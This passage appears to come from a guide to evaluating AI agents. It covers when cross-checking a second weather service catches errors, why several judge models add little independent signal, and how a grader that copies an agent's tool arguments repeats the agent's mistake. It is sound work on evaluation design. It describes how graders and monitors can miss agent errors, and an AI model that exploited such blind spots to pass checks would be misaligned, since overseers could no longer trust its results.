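| The first service returns a corrupted value | Yes, if the difference exceeds the tolerance |
| The first service reports yesterday's forecast without saying so | Yes, if the second is up to date and the forecast has changed |
| Both services use the same faulty station | No |
| The agent asks both services about Manchester | No |
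| The agent converts 18 °C to 66 °F | No, because both readings are right |
| The agent never calls the second service | No |

When two weather services disagree, the agent doesn't know which one is wrong. Both may be right, since forecasts from different sources often differ by a degree or two. The task should therefore specify which source to use as the reference and how large a difference calls for a closer look. For a calculation, a different method is often a better test than another copy of the same tool. For example, an agent can check a root by substituting it into the original equation, which doesn't depend on the program that found it.

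Adding judge models is a weak substitute for an independent source. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judge models provided about as much information as two independent votes, because they tended to make the same mistakes. They may provide even less if all nine read the same incomplete output.

The grader can make the second call itself, so the test doesn't depend on whether the agent checks. But if the grader copies the arguments from the agent's trace, it will repeat the agent's mistake and look up Manchester. To catch that mistake, the grader has to take the city from the user's question.
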